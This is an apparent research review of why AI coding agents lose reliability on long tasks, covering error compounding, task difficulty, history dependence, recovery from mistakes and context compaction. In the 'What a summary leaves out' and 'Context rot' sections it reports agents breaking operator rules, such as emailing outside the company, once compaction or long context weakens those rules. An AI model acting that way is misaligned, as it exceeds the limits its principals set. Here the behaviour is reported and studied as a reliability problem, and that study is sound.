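Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks are changes to a familiar web framework, on which an agent has a half-life of 16 hours. The other half are bugs in code that runs several processes at once, on which its half-life is one hour. The hazard is constant within each group. Across the whole benchmark, the agent succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 34% of nine-hour tasks. Someone who treated those figures as describing a single run would conclude that the hazard falls from 27% in the first hour to less than 5% in the ninth. The apparent drop occurs because nearly all the successes on eight-hour tasks are on the web framework, where the hazard is low.

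This is a known problem in survival analysis, and Ord had warned of it in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao found that any log-logistic curve with b of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. In Zhao's statistical model, a Weibull fit with a k of 0.6 shows only that k within each task is at least 0.6. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling (k of 0.6), constant (k of 1) or rising (k of 2). Zhao also simulated a mixture of tasks with constant hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, lower than the typical value Hamilton had found for agents.

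### Tasks an agent always or never solves

METR's data leave little doubt that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen examined sets of repeated runs, in which one agent attempts one task several times. In 83% of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If an agent's chance of success depended only on task length, and runs were independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of sets. Even 60% is high because agents nearly always solve the shortest tasks and nearly always fail the longest.

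The pattern is clearer near an agent's limit, where task length is least useful for predicting success. On about two-thirds of METR's tasks near GPT-5's horizon, its runs either all succeeded or all failed. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs would all agree on only about 3% of tasks.

This rules out the same step reliability on every task, but it is compatible with compounding. An agent with 95% step reliability succeeds on a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. If an agent is slightly less reliable at each step with an obscure build system than with a popular web framework, it can fail almost every 100-step task that uses the build system. Another explanation is that some tasks contain one step the agent cannot do at all. In both cases, success can drop abruptly from one task to the next while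 the average over many tasks declines smoothly as tasks get longer.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays roughly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Accounting for this moved some horizons in that range outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. When the horizon rose from 4 to 15 minutes, agents became only slightly more successful at tasks of every length.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also reports an abrupt drop in success at about one minute, where METR's collection changes from single-step questions to tasks that agents have to work through. One of the three-second questions is which of four files is a shell script, while one nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The drop may therefore reflect the change in the kind of task more than the extra time. Nguyen and Fithian expect that tasks longer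 than 30 hours could produce further flat or steep stretches. If a future chart shows a sudden fall, a change in the tasks would need to be ruled out before attributing the fall to the agents.

### Evidence from repeated runs

Repeated runs can also help show whether the hazard changes within a task, because they keep the task the same. If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Requiring two separate runs to both succeed also squares it, so the two changes lower the chance of success equally, whether the task is easy or hard. This also holds for a mixture of tasks if the mix of easy and hard ones is similar at every length. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would then succeed on both of two runs for half of all four-hour tasks.

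If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of a doubled task is riskier than the first, so doubling the length lowers the success rate more than requiring a second success at the original length. The task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding twice would then be more than four hours, while with a falling hazard it would be less.

Zhao applied this method to METR's individual runs. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 121 minutes on the original tasks, so with a constant hazard it would have a 50% chance of succeeding on both of two runs of a task about 60 minutes long. Zhao estimates that length at about 100 minutes instead, which suggests that the hazard rises steeply. The five strongest agents on the original tasks all showed a statistically significant rise. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which matters because runs launched together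 might succeed or fail together due to a shared technical fault, making the hazard seem to rise.

In the main analysis of METR's larger 2026 collection, nine of the ten strongest agents showed a significantly rising hazard, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks with actual human timings. No version of the analysis on either collection found significant evidence of a falling hazard, though this doesn't rule one out.

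The case for a rising hazard also depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, including that tasks of different lengths contain the same mix of difficulty and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. METR never tests an agent on the same task at two lengths. If long tasks are a different kind of work, Zhao's result could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, even if agents don't deteriorate during a run. The evidence is also largely the same pattern that Nguyen and Fithian found, in which an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, requiring a second success would not lower its success rate, and this method would show an extremely steep rise in hazard. Experiments that alter an agent's history or vary the length of one task can test for deterioration more directly.

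### A test with counted steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, avoided the problems of measuring task length in human time by building artificial tasks with a known number of steps. Nine models attempted four kinds of task, mostly 2 to 32 steps long, for a total of 10,664 runs. The first three were tracking account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and editing a short string. In the fourth, an agent had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain, where each link became visible only after the agent had inspected the one before.

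Mittal tested whether success declines along the geometric curve p^n, along a straight line, or by collapsing past a threshold. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success collapsed past a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. Each curve has at most five task lengths, which is enough to distinguish a gradual decline from a sharp drop, but not one smooth curve from another.

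The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. Success fell fastest in string editing, where one early wrong edit makes every later result wrong. For the strongest models, it fell most slowly in variable tracking, because a later assignment can replace an earlier value, including a wrong one.

The hidden chain most resembles a coding agent's work, since the agent chooses its own tool calls and learns from each result. Seven of the nine models had perfect scores at two steps, and none scored above 0.33 at 16. The table shows four of the models, along with the 16-step score that compounding would predict from each model's eight-step result.

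| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps, predicted | 16 steps, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The predicted score at 16 steps is the square of the score at eight, since 16 steps are twice as many. For Qwen2.5-72B, that gives 0.76, nearly six times the actual score. This is a real sudden drop, and changing the axis would not remove it. GPT-4o-mini seems to have one earlier, between four and eight steps.

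The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts for each. With so few attempts, DeepSeek-V3's shortfall could easily be chance, but the shortfalls of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are large enough to make chance unlikely. One possible cause in Mittal's results is that models sometimes produced output the harness could not interpret as a valid action. This happened in 21% of all runs and became more common as tasks got longer. All nine models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the lengths at which they failed don't show where current agents fail.

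Within the longer runs, Mittal also found that the share of steps agents got right averaged 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But that average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and agents rarely recovered from a first error. In the account-balance task, an agent that makes one addition mistake will report wrong balances from then on, even if it handles every later transaction correctly. Those balances count as errors, although the agent's step reliability may not have changed.

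## Do long tasks have more steps to get wrong, or do later steps become harder?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake, and later steps also become harder when the agent has to build on its own faulty work. This added difficulty has a large effect when researchers score each piece of a coding job separately. It may affect the chance of completing the whole job much less, because an agent that leaves faulty work behind has often already failed the job.

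Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why success might fall as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of single bugs but completes only 10% of jobs that contain ten bugs. The first reason is error compounding, which would lower the rate to 35% even if every bug in the long jobs were as easy as the single ones. The second is that the long jobs may contain harder bugs, and one hard bug can be enough to make a job fail. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithms, found that success became practically impossible once a model was consistently wrong on a single step, even if it still did the rest very well. The third is history dependence, which means that the agent's earlier work may make later bugs harder. A careless fix to the first bug can break code that the fifth depends on, or a long record of failed attempts can mislead the model. Starting a new conversation halfway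 through might help with the misleading record, but it wouldn't make the harder bugs any easier.

### Comparing a full run with its parts

To tell these explanations apart, Peng and colleagues propose dividing a task into stages that software can check. Researchers run the agent on each stage from a checkpoint, a saved state in which the earlier stages are correct. They multiply the success rates to predict how often the agent will complete the whole task, then compare the prediction with how often it does so from start to finish. Hard stages lower the prediction as well as the actual success rate, because the agent does badly on them even from a correct checkpoint.

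In their example, an agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. The prediction for all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If the agent completes the full task only 10% of the time, something other than compounding seems to be involved. Peng and colleagues measure the gap with the horizon residual:

ln(predicted success / observed success)

The residual here is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative residual means the agent did better in the full run than predicted from its separate results.

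A positive residual doesn't identify the cause. Even if researchers calculate it for each stage, a problem may appear in a later stage than the one where it began. If the agent changes a function during the first repair in a way that the tests miss, and only the third repair uses that function, the shortfall will appear at the third. The checkpoints can also make the work easier. In a full run, the agent has to discover that the API needs updating, but in a separate stage it may be told to "update the API." It may also get more total time when it does the stages separately. Either difference could produce a positive residual even when the agent's history has done no harm.

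The test also needs many runs. In Peng and colleagues' example, 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the full task would leave the size of the shortfall uncertain, anywhere from 1.7-fold to tenfold by their approximate formula. When they reviewed the literature in July 2026, they found no study that had carried out the whole procedure. Two coding benchmarks come fairly close.

### Fixing bugs on top of earlier fixes

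*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, almost all three bugs long. The bugs in a chain are in chronological order and involve overlapping files, functions or classes. Seven models attempted the chains in the same harness, with three ways of managing the context window.

In one condition, the agent started each bug with a correct repository, in which the original developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs were already in place. Agents solved an average of 58.9% of bugs this way. In another condition, the agent started a new conversation for each bug but kept its own earlier changes to the code, and the average fell to 36.5%. The rate fell for all 21 combinations of model and context management.

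The table shows the percentage of bugs solved at each position in three-bug chains, for three of the models.

| Model | Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Correct repository | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent's own changes | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct repository | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent's own changes | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
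| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct repository | 60.1 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent's own changes | 59.8 | 36.1 | 19.6 |

The later bugs were slightly easier than the first when agents started from correct code, so harder bugs can't explain the decline. Forgetting earlier work wasn't the main cause either. In a third condition, agents kept the whole conversation from one bug to the next, and the average hardly changed, at 36.9%. Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%.

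Jin and colleagues then examined the 663 failures on second and third bugs among agents that kept their full transcript within each bug. In 318 of them, or 48%, the same system had solved the bug when it started from a correct repository. Some of these 318 failures may be due to chance, since an agent can solve a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. In the other 345, the agent also failed when it started from a correct repository, so its earlier changes may not have been the reason.

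When the researchers could trace a problem to a particular file, the agent had done too little earlier about nine times as often as it had done too much. In a chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the correct fix to an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two mentioned in the bug report. A test for a later bug then failed, even though the agent had correctly changed the file which that bug was about. In another project, amaranth, an agent fixing one bug also rewrote three unrelated files. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

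Agents solved every bug in a chain 20.0% of the time when each bug started from a correct repository, and 17.0% of the time when they inherited their own changes. Peng and colleagues note that the study did not combine its separate results into a prediction for the whole chain. The 20.0% figure can roughly serve as that prediction, because it counts the chains in which an agent solved every bug from a clean start. Using it this way gives a residual of ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16, far below the 1.41 in their hypothetical example.

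The two results are compatible if inherited changes mainly hurt the agent in chains it has already failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the third bug in about 20% of chains and every bug in 19%, so when it solved a third bug, it had nearly always solved the first two. An unfinished fix made later bugs much harder, but the chain had already failed by then. Some of the later failures may be the same failure counted again, as in the MONAI chain, where the later test depended on changes that the agent should have made earlier. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent sometimes could not have known about such requirements from the earlier bug report.

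A few combinations even completed more chains when they built on their own work, including GPT-5.5 when its harness summarised older parts of the conversation. But three bugs are too few to show what happens over dozens. The results also depend on how Jin and colleagues selected the chains. They kept only those in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had solved more than half of the bugs from correct repositories.

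### Continuous development of one codebase

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested longer sequences in *SWE-Milestone*. They reconstructed 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. A milestone is a group of related changes that together add or improve some functionality, and it affects 27 files on average. They ran twelve models in four harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. Agents scored above 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous development was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

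The drop is larger than in *ChainSWE*, but these figures are partial-credit scores rather than success rates. Each score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. Recall is the share of a milestone's target tests that the agent makes pass, and precision compares the tests it fixes with the tests it breaks. A typical milestone has about 17 target tests and 6,200 others that should keep passing. If an agent gets 15 of the 17 to pass but breaks 60 of the others (less than 1%), its recall is 88%, its precision is 21% and its score is 34%. By the stricter standard of passing every test, the best result in continuous development was 13.37%, by Gemini 3 Pro.

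The gap between 80% and 38% is therefore not yet a horizon residual. To calculate one, researchers would need the success rate for each milestone, and would have to multiply these rates along each chain of dependent milestones. Compounding could account for much of the gap. Suppose the 80% were a success rate for each milestone, and an agent could complete a milestone only if it had completed all the earlier ones. Its average success rate across nine milestones would then be 38%, even if it got no worse as it went on. The real milestones depend less on one another, so compounding probably explains less of the gap than this calculation suggests.

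Total recall across the milestones grew almost steadily as the work went on, so agents were still able to add new functions. Precision levelled off because they broke existing functions and did not repair them quickly enough. In an analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, some broken tests stayed broken through many later milestones, while others recovered. Agents also scored lower on milestones that required larger changes, so the difficulty of individual milestones mattered too.

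Agents also benefited from their earlier work for part of the run. In roughly the first half, after an initial period of exploration, they typically needed about 17% fewer turns than for the same milestones in isolation, because they already knew the code. Later they needed more turns than in isolation, because they spent time on accumulated errors. A run can therefore be easier than its separate parts at one point and harder at another, and a single residual for the whole run would average the two.

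### Mistakes left in the conversation

Each step an agent takes builds on the earlier text of its conversation as well as its earlier changes to the code. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this text by having models keep a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to the total. The model needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and it doesn't have to plan because the words it receives determine what to look up.

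All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also scored each addition separately from the total it started with. If the total should be 40 but the model has 50, and the next word is worth 7, 57 counts as correct. With this scoring, one old mistake doesn't make every later answer wrong, as it did with Mittal's account balances, but accuracy still declined from turn to turn.

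To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models still did worse than on their first turn, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the length of the text. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of errors with another error.

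This is better evidence of cause than a falling success rate, because the researchers changed the errors while keeping the task and the turn the same. It is harder to tell how much the effect matters in real work. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three other agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. None of those benchmarks was about programming, and an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons.

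*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar effect in small code models. Models scored 6.1 percentage points lower when shown their own failed program than when allowed to start again. Showing them successful solutions to other tasks, which added a similar amount of code, did not lower scores, so the drop came from the failed attempt rather than the extra text. The drop disappeared in the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters and is still tiny by current standards. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions also repeated wrong answers from earlier in the conversation, and became more likely to do so as the number of mistakes grew.

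An error can also persist without making the model any worse at its current step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a series of records without reasoning first. The model had to number each record and flag any it had seen before. Partway through, Serval changed one number in the history to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, still adding one correctly each time. An agent might similarly do careful work based on a mistaken note. When Serval put the correct count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

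In the same experiment, harder stages could easily be mistaken for history dependence. Over 400 steps, the model made no counting mistakes when Serval left the history alone. But it became worse at recognising repeated records, and its rate of first errors rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps before step 200 to 11 per 1,000 afterwards. Part of the reason is that a record can reappear after a gap of 300 steps only late in the run. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more repeats late in the run than early on. However, it also began to flag new records as repeats, which it had almost never done before step 200, so harder questions do not fully explain the rise in errors.

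### Does reasoning solve the problem?

Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Asking models to check their earlier work was less successful. It helped some Gemma models at first, but the checks used up the context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

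A coding agent often has to look back at what a failed change did in order to debug it. *Contextual Drag*, by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), tested a similar situation. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check the solutions, and asked for a new answer. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a test of reasoning about code, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 76% to 55% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 89% to 81%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, the models' new answers still had a similar structure to the wrong ones.

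The strongest models were much less affected. GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini Pro lost at most about eight points on competition mathematics, and on some problem sets they lost nothing. Cheng and colleagues did not test these three on code. They also chose problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time, so the drops would probably be smaller on easier work. Reasoning and better models seem to have greatly reduced the effect of past errors, but the claim that reasoning eliminates it holds only for tasks where the model can ignore what it did before.

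### When agents repair their own mistakes

Multiplying the stage success rates assumes that a failed stage stays failed, but in a full run an agent can go back and fix it. If the agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time later finds and fixes half of its failures, its success rate for each repair rises to 90%, and it completes the full task 66% of the time instead of 41%. The residual is then −0.47.

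An agent's repairs can also hide a decline in its initial success rate. If the agent's history lowered that rate from 80% to 60%, but the agent later fixed half of its failures, it would end up at 80%. The residual would be zero, although later work had become harder. To see both effects, researchers would need to record whether the agent succeeded at first and whether it succeeded in the end.

In practice, agents often recover from their errors. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful runs by command-line coding agents had recovered from at least one error. Before recovery became impossible, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed ones. In *LH-Bench* (2026), agents turning visual designs into working code corrected 70% of 590 errors. They corrected more than 85% when they received structured messages like those from a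 compiler, but only 17% when the signal was an ambiguous configuration problem. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate in web and desktop tasks, where agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (about 52%), often within a few steps.

These rates include many errors that are easy to notice. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested errors that usually produce no warning, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line and getting a message that the request succeeded. The researchers restarted 12 models just after 129 such errors, most of which another model had made. The best model recovered fully in 16% of attempts without help, and in 27% when the researchers described the error and suggested a repair. Full recovery was a strict standard, because the agent had to correct the error, finish the task and, in some tasks, tell the user about the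 error. The researchers had also confirmed that a fix existed for only 57 of the 129 errors. Still, with repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered fully from 13 of 18 fixable errors in one set of customer-service tasks, so finding the error and working out what to do about it seem to be a large part of the difficulty.

Agents may also fail to correct an error when they have evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes successful runs, where agents presumably used such evidence more often.

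A coding agent's chance of repairing a mistake therefore depends heavily on the tests it can run. A change that stops the program from compiling produces an error message immediately. The incomplete fix in the MONAI chain produced no immediate error, and the problem appeared only when the evaluators ran the tests for a later bug.

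## What happens as the context window fills?

When a run outgrows the context window, the harness has to delete or summarise part of its history, and the agent may lose something it still needs. The text that remains can also cause trouble, because models use long prompts less reliably than short ones. Both effects show up clearly in experiments designed to find them, but they matter less in ordinary bug fixing, where strong models in 2026 kept nearly all their accuracy even when the harness cut their history drastically.

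### A run as a token budget

Suppose an agent with a 200,000-token window is working on the four-layer migration that separates customers' surnames from their given names. After about 60 steps, its window might be divided like this (the numbers are illustrative).

| Use of the window | Tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 25 source files of 3,000 tokens each | 75,000 | 90,000 |
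| 6 test logs of 8,000 tokens each | 48,000 | 138,000 |
| 60 messages and edits of 500 tokens each | 30,000 | 168,000 |
| Space reserved for the next answer | 20,000 | 188,000 |

The remaining 12,000 tokens can hold one more test log and one more file. After that, the harness can drop old tool results, replace the history with a summary, or start a new conversation from notes. A 5,000-token summary would shrink the prompt to 20,000 tokens and leave the agent another 160,000. But it would reduce the 25 files to a list of names, and it might reduce the six test logs to a single sentence, "The storage tests pass."

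Some harnesses start cutting much earlier. The one built for *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) resembles the coding tool Cursor and acts at three thresholds. With a 200,000-token window, it would start at 80,000 tokens by reducing files the agent had not opened for five turns to little more than their imports and function signatures. At 120,000 it would summarise all but the first two and last three turns, and at 190,000 it would keep only the last two turns and the current state of the project. Cost is one reason to cut early. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured three open-weight models and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

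Claude Opus 4.5 had a 200,000-token window in late 2025, and leading models now have about five times as much. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for that model. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's model, including up to 922,000 for input. For comparison, *War and Peace* is about 750,000 tokens long.

Most runs on standard benchmarks stay well below these limits. When Belcak and colleagues let the full history accumulate on SWE-bench Verified, half of Opus 4.5's runs never exceeded 32,000 tokens, and the longest reached 200,000. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the corresponding figures were 18,000 and 173,000.

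### Missing text

Much of a large codebase never enters the context window, and the harness may later drop parts that did, so the agent has to work without the missing parts. If the harness has dropped the new database schema, the agent might write storage code for a column called "surname" when the column is named "family_name".

The harm depends largely on whether the agent can get the text back. Belcak and colleagues gave GPT 5.6 Sol long documents either in full in the prompt or as files it could search and read in pieces. Across seven benchmarks, it scored 1 to 31 points higher with the files. Some of these benchmarks favour search commands (one asks for 32 marked numbers scattered through a long text), so the largest gains may be weak evidence about reading code. Still, the model did not need the whole text in its prompt at once.

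*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting old text with summarising it. The agent, which used the model MiniMax-M3, operated simulated applications and could look up earlier information again. With budgets of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarising it, or slightly better. Deletion did much worse only at the tightest budget, where it succeeded 42.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% for summaries. Neither method worked as well as keeping the full history.

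A coding agent can reopen a source file, but the conversation may hold its only record of a fix it tried and abandoned. *T1* (2026), a study of agents trained to work in a terminal, describes a training campaign in which a badly chosen setting made 98.3% of full summaries fail. When a summary failed, the harness kept only a short fragment of the conversation history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs reached their time limits. This was an accident rather than a controlled experiment, but one would expect agents to repeat work when they have their files and no record of their actions.

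### What a summary leaves out

A summary can describe the state of the work accurately and still omit a sentence that matters later. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this by giving an agent a rule near the start of each session, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long series of harmless tasks followed, and then a request that would break the rule. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, never broke a rule while the full history was in the prompt. After the history was compacted once, they broke the rule in 30% of runs.

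To test whether the missing rule was the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to one of the models, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put it back. In a further test with three models, rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs, while GLM-5.1 broke them in 53% of runs when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek's model.

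These summaries were deliberately short, and violations rose from 7% to 28% as Chen reduced the word limit from 300 to 15. Compaction had much less effect on safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. Violations of these norms rose by 6 percentage points on average, compared with 50 for a company's own rules. Many instructions in a software project are more like the company's rules. For example, a model has no general reason to assume that a team wants its public API to stay unchanged until the next major version.

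Compaction can also disrupt an agent that could easily recover the lost facts. At 590 points where a compaction had occurred, Min and colleagues restored the applications to the same state and let the agent continue from either the recent history or the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action failed or was invalid more often, adding about one error in every nine continuations. From the second action onwards, it also repeated old requests noticeably more often. Min and colleagues suggest that a summary makes it harder for the agent to tell where it is in the task, although they could not separate this from the effect of omitted or distorted details.

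Average success rates can hide some of this damage. As the context budget shrank, the number of tasks that the agent solved in only one of two runs rose, because compaction had made some reliable successes occasional.

On real bug fixes, however, frequent compaction did surprisingly little harm. Belcak and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six benchmarks with limits from 48,000 down to 8,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed between 3.7 points below and 5.6 points above the full-history result, and each model lost more than two points in at most five of 22 settings. They then had the agent update a summary after every action and discarded the rest of the conversation.

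| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, summary after every action | Median peak context, full history | Median peak context, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% | 18,000 | 7,000 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% | 17,000 | 8,000 |

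GPT 5.6 Sol's loss on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, amounts to three tasks.

Chen's results probably differ from these because the summaries had to preserve different information. Belcak and colleagues' harness repeated the original task after every compaction, and a SWE-bench task states most of its requirements at the start. Chen's rules appeared only in the conversation. When Chen moved them into the standing instructions, which the harness kept, compaction caused no additional violations. A requirement that a user adds at step 40 is therefore at greater risk of being lost than one in the original request.

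Model quality may also matter. Mittal tested mostly older models on artificial tasks and found that shortening the history made success decline more steeply as the number of steps grew. The log-odds of success fell by 0.69 for each doubling of the number of steps, compared with 0.44 when the history was not shortened.

### Context rot

Context rot is the decline in a model's accuracy as the text in its window grows, even when the information it needs is still there. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported an early version of this effect, in which models used information in the middle of a long input less well than information near either end.

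*Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, a company that works on text retrieval for AI, tested 18 models by hiding a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asking a question about it. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. Chroma kept the question and the hidden sentence the same while adding more irrelevant text. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the sentence that answered it. Adding even one misleading sentence, such as advice from a college professor, also lowered accuracy.

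The "lost in the middle" problem still occurs, but not in every test. The position of the sentence made no notable difference in Chroma's test, while *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports a 14-point drop in accuracy when a model had to retrieve an item from the middle of a 500,000-token context.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) points out that results from long documents may not carry over to agents, because an agent's context also contains tool results and its own earlier decisions. *AgentLongBench* (2026) used records of agents interacting with an environment and found that models had more trouble extracting answers from dense tool logs, even when the total length was the same. For a coding agent, 8,000 tokens of test output with one important line may therefore be worse than as much readable source code.

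Instructions can also lose their effect while they are still in the prompt. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. One of them, Mistral Large 3, obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with positive requirements stayed at 100%. Gamage attributes the difference to what obeying each kind of instruction adds to the conversation. An agent that has to add a line to the change log after every edit produces a new example of the rule each time it obeys, but obeying a ban on editing generated files adds nothing that reinforces the ban.

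Fading doesn't always happen this quickly. In Chen's experiments, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was still visible in a 5,900-token conversation.

### Distraction by old work

An agent's earlier output can mislead it as well as take up space. Planted mistakes caused further mistakes in several of the experiments on history dependence, but output that was once correct can also distract the agent later. If the agent reads a file at step 5 and edits it at step 20, the old version stays in the prompt along with a record of the change. The model has to combine the two correctly to know what the file now contains.

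In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could resume an earlier task after a lot of unrelated work. They split each web task into two parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then finding restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a chosen length, up to 150,000 tokens.

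The paper's abstract says that success fell from 40–50% to less than 10%, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a survey of agent failures, repeats those figures. They do not fit o4-mini, the only reasoning model in the test, whose success rate fell from 46.2% to 21.2% at 150,000 tokens. GPT-4.1's fell from 44.4% to 2.7% at the same length.

Chung and colleagues' breakdown shows that retrieval failed often, although the survey attributes the failures mainly to lost objectives and loops "rather than to outright retrieval failure". Across all the lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72% of runs, and o4-mini failed to in 41%. Many of these agents continued with the last unrelated task instead, for example by looking for restaurants on Yelp when the user wanted a map of a Six Flags park. About 44% of GPT-4.1's runs and 43% of o4-mini's reached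 the step limit with the agent stuck in a loop.

Some of the drop may have come from where the agent started more than from the length of the history. After inserting the unrelated tasks, the researchers moved the agent to the website where the last of them had ended, so it had to find its way back before it could start. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks involved programming.

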